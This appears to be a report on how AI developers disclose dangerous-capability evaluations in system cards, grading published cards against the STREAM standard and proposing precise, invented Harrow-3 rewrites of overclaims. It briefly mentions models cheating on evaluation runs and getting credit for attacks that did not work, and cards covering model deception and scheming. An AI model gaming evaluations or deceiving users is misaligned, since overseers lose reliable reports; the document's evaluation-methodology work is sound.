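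The tasks are also narrow in ways that longer versions wouldn't fix. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added the missing long and open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone using only the time horizon to judge whether models could take over AI research would have missed these weaknesses. The lack of long tasks had hidden how capable the models were, while the lack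 of open-ended tasks had made them look more capable than they were.

### Rewriting overclaims

Most overclaims in a card come from a few stock phrases, and nearly all of these phrases have a counterpart that claims too little. The results in this table are invented, and each row is a separate example.

| Draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| "Harrow-3 can take over a hospital network." | "Harrow-3 took over 9 of 10 simulated office networks. Nobody was defending them, so we do not know how it would do against a real hospital." |
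| "Harrow-3 cannot take over a hospital network." | "Harrow-3 took over none of 10 simulated networks with 20 million tokens per attempt. It was still making progress when the tokens ran out." |
| "Harrow-3 has expert-level knowledge of security." | "Harrow-3 scored 78% on our quiz and twelve hospital security managers scored 64%. The model could search the web and the managers could not. We did not compare them on practical work." |
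| "Harrow-3 is below expert level." | "Harrow-3 exploited 11 of 40 flaws, with four hours for each. Three experts exploited 19 with no time limit. We do not know who would do better with equal time." |
| "We found no evidence that Harrow-3 can write ransomware." | "Two engineers spent 12 hours asking the released version of Harrow-3 for ransomware, and it always refused. We did not test a helpful-only version, so we do not know whether it could write it." |
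| "We found evidence that Harrow-3 can write ransomware." | "Harrow-3 wrote one program that resembles ransomware. We have not run it and do not know whether it works." |
| "Harrow-3 scored 70% overall." | "Harrow-3 scored 90% at finding flaws and 50% at exploiting them. We have no valid score for disabling backups, so we do not give a total." |
| "Harrow-3 scored only 30% overall." | "Harrow-3 scored 90% at finding flaws and 15% on each of the other four parts." |

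"Can do X" is the most tempting of these phrases, because a proxy test usually has a name that sounds like the real thing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a direct check in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of general capability. A high place on the index was therefore a poor basis for claiming that a model could do an Epoch employee's job. The result doesn't justify writing that the models "cannot do office work" either, because the tasks came from one research organisation and other employers have different work and standards.

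A total score can hide a missing part of a test even when every number in it is correct. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic work tasks in 11 fields. The Turkish technology site Tamindir, in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, gives the leading scores as 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra. According to SemiAnalysis, safety filters had lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. When SemiAnalysis left out the three fields where the filters operated (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), Astra came first.

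The ranking depends on whether readers want to know what the models can do or what customers can get from them. Carbon led in biology, but SemiAnalysis attributes that to looser filters. Every model scored zero in law, which a total of 12% doesn't show. A card that reports such a total should list the score for each field beside it and mark the fields where refusals affected the result.

### From the results to the release

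A developer with an incomplete battery still has to decide whether to release the model. The last group of criteria in STREAM covers how the developer got from the evidence to that decision. The developer can address these criteria once, for all its tests together.

| | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | What the developer concluded about capability and risk, and how this affected its decisions | How much each evaluation contributed, and any other important evidence |
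| What would change it | Which results or other evidence could have changed the conclusion significantly | Whether the developer registered this interpretation beforehand |
| Near future | How performance might improve over 3–6 months as people find better ways to use the model, and what that means for the risk; also over 12–24 months if the developer publishes the weights | The reasoning, and a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold |
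| Time | Some statement of how long the relevant teams had to interpret the results before release | A rough figure, such as dates or a number of days |
| Disagreement | Whether notable doubts or disagreements arose | What they were and how the developer dealt with them, or how it would have done so if none arose |

Ranking the evidence is especially useful when some of it is missing. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, the developer ranks a trial with novices as primary evidence, red teaming as important, and a multiple-choice benchmark as supporting. If the developer had not run the trial, readers could see immediately that the conclusion lacked its primary evidence.

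The same example cites 12 threat scenarios as important evidence but doesn't describe them, because the details would be hazardous. A card that relies on withheld evidence should state whether the conclusion would be the same without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close to this. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how heavily the conclusions depend on evidence they can't check.

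If a battery is incomplete, the statement of what would change the conclusion should include the missing tests. Harrow could write: "We will repeat the backup tests by 1 March. If Harrow-3 disables the backups in more than 2 of 20 attempts, we will restrict access to approved customers." Unlike "We will continue to monitor the risk," this commits Harrow to a next step and lets outsiders know when to ask about it.

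The time allowed for interpretation helps explain why a battery is incomplete. In the STREAM example, the developer finishes testing on 23 December, the evaluation team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, and the model goes on sale on 25 January. If the team had found a broken test in the first week, it might have had time to fix it. METR says that a time-horizon measurement normally takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software running the tasks breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. If Harrow received its last results two days before release, readers should doubt that anyone had time to look for a misconfigured server.

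Reporting disagreement among the people who saw the evidence also helps readers, because it shows how close the decision was. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three of the eight members of the core safety team disagree with how the majority interprets the risk. One finds some observations from the novice trial more worrying than its scores, another wants four to six more weeks of red teaming, and the third thinks the developer should plan for the model to cross the threshold within three months. A panel of three outside experts backs the majority by two to one. Most companies would dislike publishing this, but writing only that "the team concluded that the risk is medium" would make a contested judgement look unanimous.

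People can disagree just as much about real evidence. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that in August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz.

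These positions are less contradictory than they look. METR's estimate came about two months after Anthropic's statement, and its range extends well below and above a twofold speed-up. The answer also depends on whether one counts the total speed-up or only AI's share of it. If the total is twofold and AI produced 80% of the extra progress, the total is right at the threshold, but AI alone accounts for a speed of about 1.8 times, slightly below it. A card that said only "below the threshold" or "above the threshold" would hide how much the answer depends on the definition.

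### Keeping the limits short

All these disclosures might bury the finding. Some cards already run to hundreds of pages, and a reader who has seen forty warnings will probably skip the next one. Caveats can also make bad news seem less serious. If Harrow follows "took control of 11 of 30 computers" with a page on the shortcomings of simulated networks, many readers will conclude that the 11 don't matter. A company that attaches a warning to every result can also claim later that it warned people about whatever problem arises.

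The editor is right about caveats that apply to every test, such as "further elicitation could improve performance". But leaving limits out also has a drawback. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, accepts that public documents have to compress a developer's internal record. His main example is OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, which rated the model's persuasive ability "Medium", although its text had only "marginally" crossed the threshold from low to medium and its voice had stayed at low. Samadi points out that people may repeat the category more readily than the qualification.

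The best answer to the editor is to put one or two sentences on limits beside each important claim and the rest in an appendix. METR (2026) does this in its summary for the Claude Opus 5.5 card. It calls its evaluation preliminary and reports that it used five tasks and had access to the model for 10 business days. It adds that it wasn't assessing the model's alignment or checking whether the model met any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also discloses that nobody paid it for the work and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. All of this takes under a minute to read, and it rules out the most likely misreading, that METR had certified the model as safe.

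In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) recommends similar disclosures, including the purpose of the test, the conditions to which its results apply, and any conflict of interest. But it warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. Developers would probably fill a compulsory "limitations" box with the same standard text in every card.

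Harrow can avoid that by deleting each caveat in turn and considering whether a careful reader would then believe something different about Harrow-3. Without "we have no valid test of disabling backups", the reader would think Harrow had tested the whole attack, so that sentence stays beside the claim. Harrow can put the temperature setting in the appendix, where a specialist will look for it, and delete "AI evaluation is a developing science".

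Journalists and customers will still quote a claim without the sentence that qualifies it, so Harrow should put the limit inside the claim where possible, as METR did with "at least 16 hours". For example, Harrow could write "Harrow-3 passed six of the twelve tests we planned, and five gave no valid result" instead of "Harrow-3 passed 86% of our tests". The first version is only nine words longer, and anyone who shortens it has to remove the limit on purpose.

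## How well published system cards meet these standards

Reed and colleagues made the closest comparison of real system cards with a reporting standard. They graded OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, looking only at benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. The companies released the cards between 16 April and 27 June 2025, before STREAM was public, so the grades show what each company chose to disclose without a checklist.

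### Three cards from spring 2025

For most tests, two researchers separately compared the card with each criterion, noted the passages that supported their judgement and wrote a short reason. All three researchers then discussed the judgements, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team, invited objections and considered them before finalising the grades. Because they were short of time, only one researcher made the first assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although all three discussed it afterwards.

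At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria can apply to a single test, because some are alternatives. At least one card met the minimum for 16 of the 23 and earned full credit for 8 of those 16. No card met the other seven for any test.

The 16 come from different cards and different tests. Individual tests did much worse:

| Card | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (fixing laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
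| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests, its best-reported | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The figure "16 of 23" applies to a hypothetical card that combines the best passage from each real one. Even that card would not meet McCaslin and colleagues' standard, which requires full credit on every applicable criterion.

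The two o3 rows are the most encouraging part of the table. The company described one test considerably better than the other in the same document, so at least some of the gap probably comes from inconsistency rather than a policy of secrecy. Reed and colleagues think many of the fixes are easy. A developer can often copy the number of questions or the human experts' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

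The seven criteria that nobody met are harder to meet. They include example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic partly met the last one by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it didn't explain how it would combine the results. A reader couldn't tell what Anthropic would conclude if a model crossed the threshold on two tests and stayed below it on three. OpenAI had also set "indicative thresholds" but hadn't shared them as fully.

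The lack of examples matters most for private tests. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons as covering "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Nobody outside the company can tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, or whether a vague answer was good enough. Publishing one question with the dangerous words blacked out would have cleared up most of this.

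The study covers only three cards, one subject and one kind of test. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they were judging the cards by their own idea of good reporting. They also chose cards that were unusually detailed for the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse than these figures suggest. But they had the impression that reporting has become more detailed over the years, so a grade from spring 2025 is not a fair basis for criticizing a card published in late 2026.

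### A wider look at benchmark reporting

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) covers far more models in far less depth. It describes a public database that gathers scores from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. The database, which is separate from the EvalCards template by Dhar and colleagues, held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

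To measure how well benchmarks are documented, the researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a list of 28 fields, such as a benchmark's goals, scoring rules, intended uses and known limitations. A benchmark's completeness is the share of these fields that are filled in, with part credit for partial answers. The median completeness is 10.7%, equivalent to 3 of the 28 fields.

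The 10.7% figure fairly reflects what a reader can find in one place, but it probably exaggerates the problem because it is a poor measure of what designers have disclosed. The database takes much of its descriptive information from automatically written summaries of benchmarks, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably had no summary, however much its designers had published elsewhere. Two fields were blank for every benchmark, and one of them, which records whether anyone still maintains the benchmark, relies on volunteers to fill it in.

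The findings on individual scores are more worrying. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that the database requires before it treats a result as reproducible. For ordinary benchmarks, it requires only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agentic tests, it requires a few more settings, including the limits on each run. No agentic result included these limits, which can change a score a great deal.

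In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers 0.0%. The true figure for developers may be higher, because a setting printed in a system card presumably counts only if someone has entered it in the database. Either way, people who compare models on a leaderboard don't have the missing settings.

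Scores are also rarely checked. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 groups of results in which different organisations had used the same metric, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. A single score without its settings is therefore a weak guide to what another laboratory would find. But this doesn't mean half of all published scores are wrong. The 181 groups aren't a random sample, and the threshold ignores chance, which could easily move a score on a 200-question quiz like Harrow's by more than 5 points.

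Most of this evidence concerns public benchmarks. Many of the dangerous-capability tests in system cards are private, so outsiders can't report a second score for them.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute grades the largest AI companies on safety twice a year and publishes the evidence behind the grades, including indicators of which companies describe their tests in any detail.

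The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, lists five of eight companies (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) as having reported nothing about elicitation. The other three described theirs with varying precision. According to the index, Google gave the number of attempts its model had at hacking tests (10 to 50) and the time budgets for its machine-learning tests. The model had either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way, so readers can see that Google tried two ways of dividing the same amount of time. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 listed several techniques that it had applied where relevant, but didn't specify which tests those were. Its card for GPT-5.4 used much the same wording months later.

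Meta improved the most. In its Llama 4 card, Meta mentioned that experts had designed tests for chemical and biological weapons but, as the Future of Life Institute notes, disclosed neither the methods nor the scope. Its 2026 report on Muse Spark has about 19 pages on the subject. Meta tested a helpful-only version and compared it with other companies' models. It also disclosed that it ran the most sensitive tests on isolated computers without external tools, so the scores are a lower bound.

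Other companies still disclose almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, found no mention of chemical, biological or cyber risk tests for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. xAI covered these risks in two pages of its card for Grok 4.1 and assigned no risk level. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws in real software, but presented the score as an achievement rather than as part of a risk assessment. Its report did not explain what the score means for a low-budget attacker or a security team.

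Seven outside experts graded the companies for the 2026 index. On risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four an F. Each grade combines six indicators, among them outside testing and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, so these aren't grades for system cards. The institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company with a C+ might therefore run excellent tests and describe them badly, or the reverse.

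The specific findings are more useful than the grades. No company had run a volunteer trial with the flagship model that the experts assessed. Google cited early results from a laboratory trial, but the volunteers had used older models. Almost no company had arranged a fully independent review of its own evaluations, and developers had paid some of the outside testers. One expert complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and never discuss how they choose which risks to test. Comparing the cards with each other won't reveal this coverage gap, because every card has it.

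Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a new model. It said that outside testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use". This does not show that OpenAI did worse than the others, since they did not disclose their timing.

### Three cards from the first half of 2026

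The Future of Life Institute summarises the chemical, biological and cyber sections of the cards for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in enough detail to apply a short checklist. The ratings below are this report's own, based on those summaries. "None listed" means that the summary doesn't mention the item, though the card itself may. All three companies have since released newer models, so the table describes early 2026 and not their latest work.

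| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Card, pages 15–25 and 48–52 | Card, pages 21–34 | Card, page 8; safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, pages 5–10 |
| Version | Clear: tested the released model and other snapshots | Clear: tested the released model and earlier checkpoints | Partial: changed the model after the final tests, but described the changes |
| Safeguards | Partial: helpful-only versions for biology; none listed for hacking | Partial: a version with fewer refusals for hacking; none listed for biology | None listed |
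| Elicitation | Partial: tools, harness and thinking settings; no token budget listed | Partial: tools and number of attempts; token limits listed only for outside testers | Partial: tools, harness and planning prompts; no token budget listed |
| Controls | None listed, though it compares the model with experts and other models | Partial: a separate verifier held the evidence of success in one hacking test | None listed, though it compares the model with web searches and earlier models |
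| Uncertainty | Partial: number of attempts on hacking tests; no intervals listed | Partial: number of attempts on hacking tests; no intervals listed | None listed |
| Gaps | Partial: nearly all hacking puzzles are saturated | Partial: hacking puzzles are saturated; ran 34 of 40 web-application tasks | Partial: written tests capture laboratory skill poorly |
| Interpretation | Clear: where experts found the model strong and weak | Clear: which attacks the model failed to complete | Partial: an overall judgement led by experts |

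The companies do best at stating the model version and explaining their conclusions. For example, Anthropic gives readers much more information than a risk level would when it reports that its expert red-teamers found Opus 4.7 good at combining published research but weak on new approaches, and too confident that its own plans would work.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training. Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.6 at hacking, and without the disclosure readers might conclude that progress had stalled.

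Google's evidence is harder to follow. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card has about a page on these risks, and much of the method is in a separate report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. STREAM would give no credit for details that appear only in that report. Readers also have to work out which of the older methods and results still apply.

Elicitation could vary a lot between subject areas within one card. Anthropic used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, for its biology tests but not for its hacking tests. In the hacking tests, the model did have a tool that let it reason between steps. Google ran its hacking tests both with and without Deep Think, its own mode for longer reasoning, and Gemini did significantly worse with it. For chemical and biological tests, the institute lists only Deep Think. If longer reasoning also hurt Gemini there, those results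 would understate what it can do. Google could remove the doubt by also publishing a score for the ordinary mode.

None of the three summaries mentions a positive or a negative control. OpenAI came closest in its hardest hacking test, where the model searched widely used software for new flaws. A separate verifier held the evidence of success, which made it harder for the model to get credit for an attack that didn't work.

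OpenAI and Anthropic both report how many attempts the model had, which matters because they score attempts differently. On one set of puzzles, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model solved it at least once in 12 tries. On CyberGym, Anthropic scored single tries. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the tries are independent, the first rule gives a score of 72% and the second gives 10% (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). Both rules are valid, but their scores should not be compared directly.

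Readers can easily miss that a test has been dropped. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported results on 23 private hacking challenges from the security lab Irregular and on simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers that it had built with Carnegie Mellon University. The institute's account of the Opus 4.7 card includes neither. Anthropic may well have had a good reason, since its newest models were solving nearly all such challenges. But readers would notice the change only if they compared the two cards, and most won't. One line for each retired test, giving the reason, would be enough to inform them.

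Cards from later in 2026 are better in places. For example, Anthropic labeled a saturated test "inconclusive", and OpenAI published dated corrections to the Astra card. But a few good passages don't show that the rest of a card has improved.

### Whether longer cards disclose more

A very short card can't disclose enough. xAI's two pages on Grok 4.1 cover about seven tests in biology, chemistry and hacking, which leaves no room for prompts, budgets or baselines.

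Above that minimum, length is a poor guide to how well a card reports capability evaluations. Anthropic's cards have grown mostly in other subjects. Its Sonnet 4.5 card had about 65 pages on scheming and misalignment and 12 on chemical and biological risk, and the later Opus 4.7 card had 11 on chemical and biological risk. OpenAI's cards had 5 pages on biology for GPT-5 and 8 for GPT-5.5. The extra pages on a model's behaviour help readers judge whether it deceives its users, but they don't help anyone interpret a virology score.

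Muse Spark's section on chemical and biological risk is longer than the equivalent sections for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, yet Meta received a lower grade for risk assessment than Anthropic or OpenAI. The grade covers more than the card, so this is only weak evidence that longer sections aren't necessarily better. The o3 card is better evidence because OpenAI met 11 criteria for one test in it and 8 for another, a difference that the card's total length can't explain.

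Much of the missing information would also take little space. The number of questions is one figure, a confidence interval is two, and "We planned a volunteer trial and did not run it" is one sentence. Example questions and full elicitation details need more space, perhaps half a page per test, so a company that runs 30 tests could reasonably put them in an appendix. A 300-page card could still omit most of the checklist, even though all of it could fit in a card of 60 pages.

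### Why reporting falls short

Reed and colleagues note that companies sometimes test models under significant time pressure before a release, and cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. A rushed team may have no time to do a second run without tools or to ask experts to check an automated grader. But it can still report the number of questions, which it already knows.

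None of the three cards from 2025 included an example question, probably in part because some details are dangerous to publish. That danger excuses the omission less than it might seem, because at least one company had already found a safe way to include an example. In 2024, OpenAI published a partly redacted question from one of its biological tests.

Fear of contamination is a good reason to keep a test private, but publishing one question out of 33 does little harm. Private tests need fuller reporting than public ones, because readers can look up details that a card omits about a public benchmark, such as the number of questions, but not about a test that only Anthropic has seen.

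Competition is a better explanation for the missing details of elicitation, which may be trade secrets. Reed and colleagues recommend attestation for these.

Competition probably discourages frankness in another way. Suppose Harrow reports that its harness crashed on 14 of 40 computers, and a rival with an equally fragile harness publishes only a score. Many customers will conclude that the rival is better at testing. Harrow gains nothing by reporting crashes first, although every company's card would be more useful if they all did. The experts who graded the 2026 index saw a similar problem in companies' safety frameworks. One objected that under these frameworks "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

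A more respectable reason for not stating what would change a conclusion is that the science is young, and a developer may not know in advance how much weight to give each result. Reed and colleagues accept this, but recommend that developers publish an indicative set of results that would raise their estimate of the risk, without promising to be bound by it. A developer that can't name even one such result should probably not be confident in its conclusion.

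None of this excuses leaving out harmless facts that the developer already has, such as the number of runs or that a planned test never took place. Developers most likely omit these facts because they face no consequences for doing so.

STREAM is voluntary, and a developer that gets an F from the Future of Life Institute pays no fine. Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no grades or pass marks, and only show readers which fields are empty. They argue that earlier checklists failed partly because people had to enter the same information repeatedly, so their database collects it automatically. This is a sensible way to reduce paperwork, but software can only collect published information, so it cannot find a token limit that a developer has not disclosed.

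The law may even discourage precise claims. California and New York punish misleading statements about catastrophic risk but require only summaries of the tests. A precise claim, such as "the model failed all 40 tasks with 10 million tokens each", can turn out to be false, so a lawyer reviewing the card will be more comfortable with "We conducted extensive testing", which can almost never be false. Companies will have little reason to overrule the lawyer until regulators ask for precise claims.
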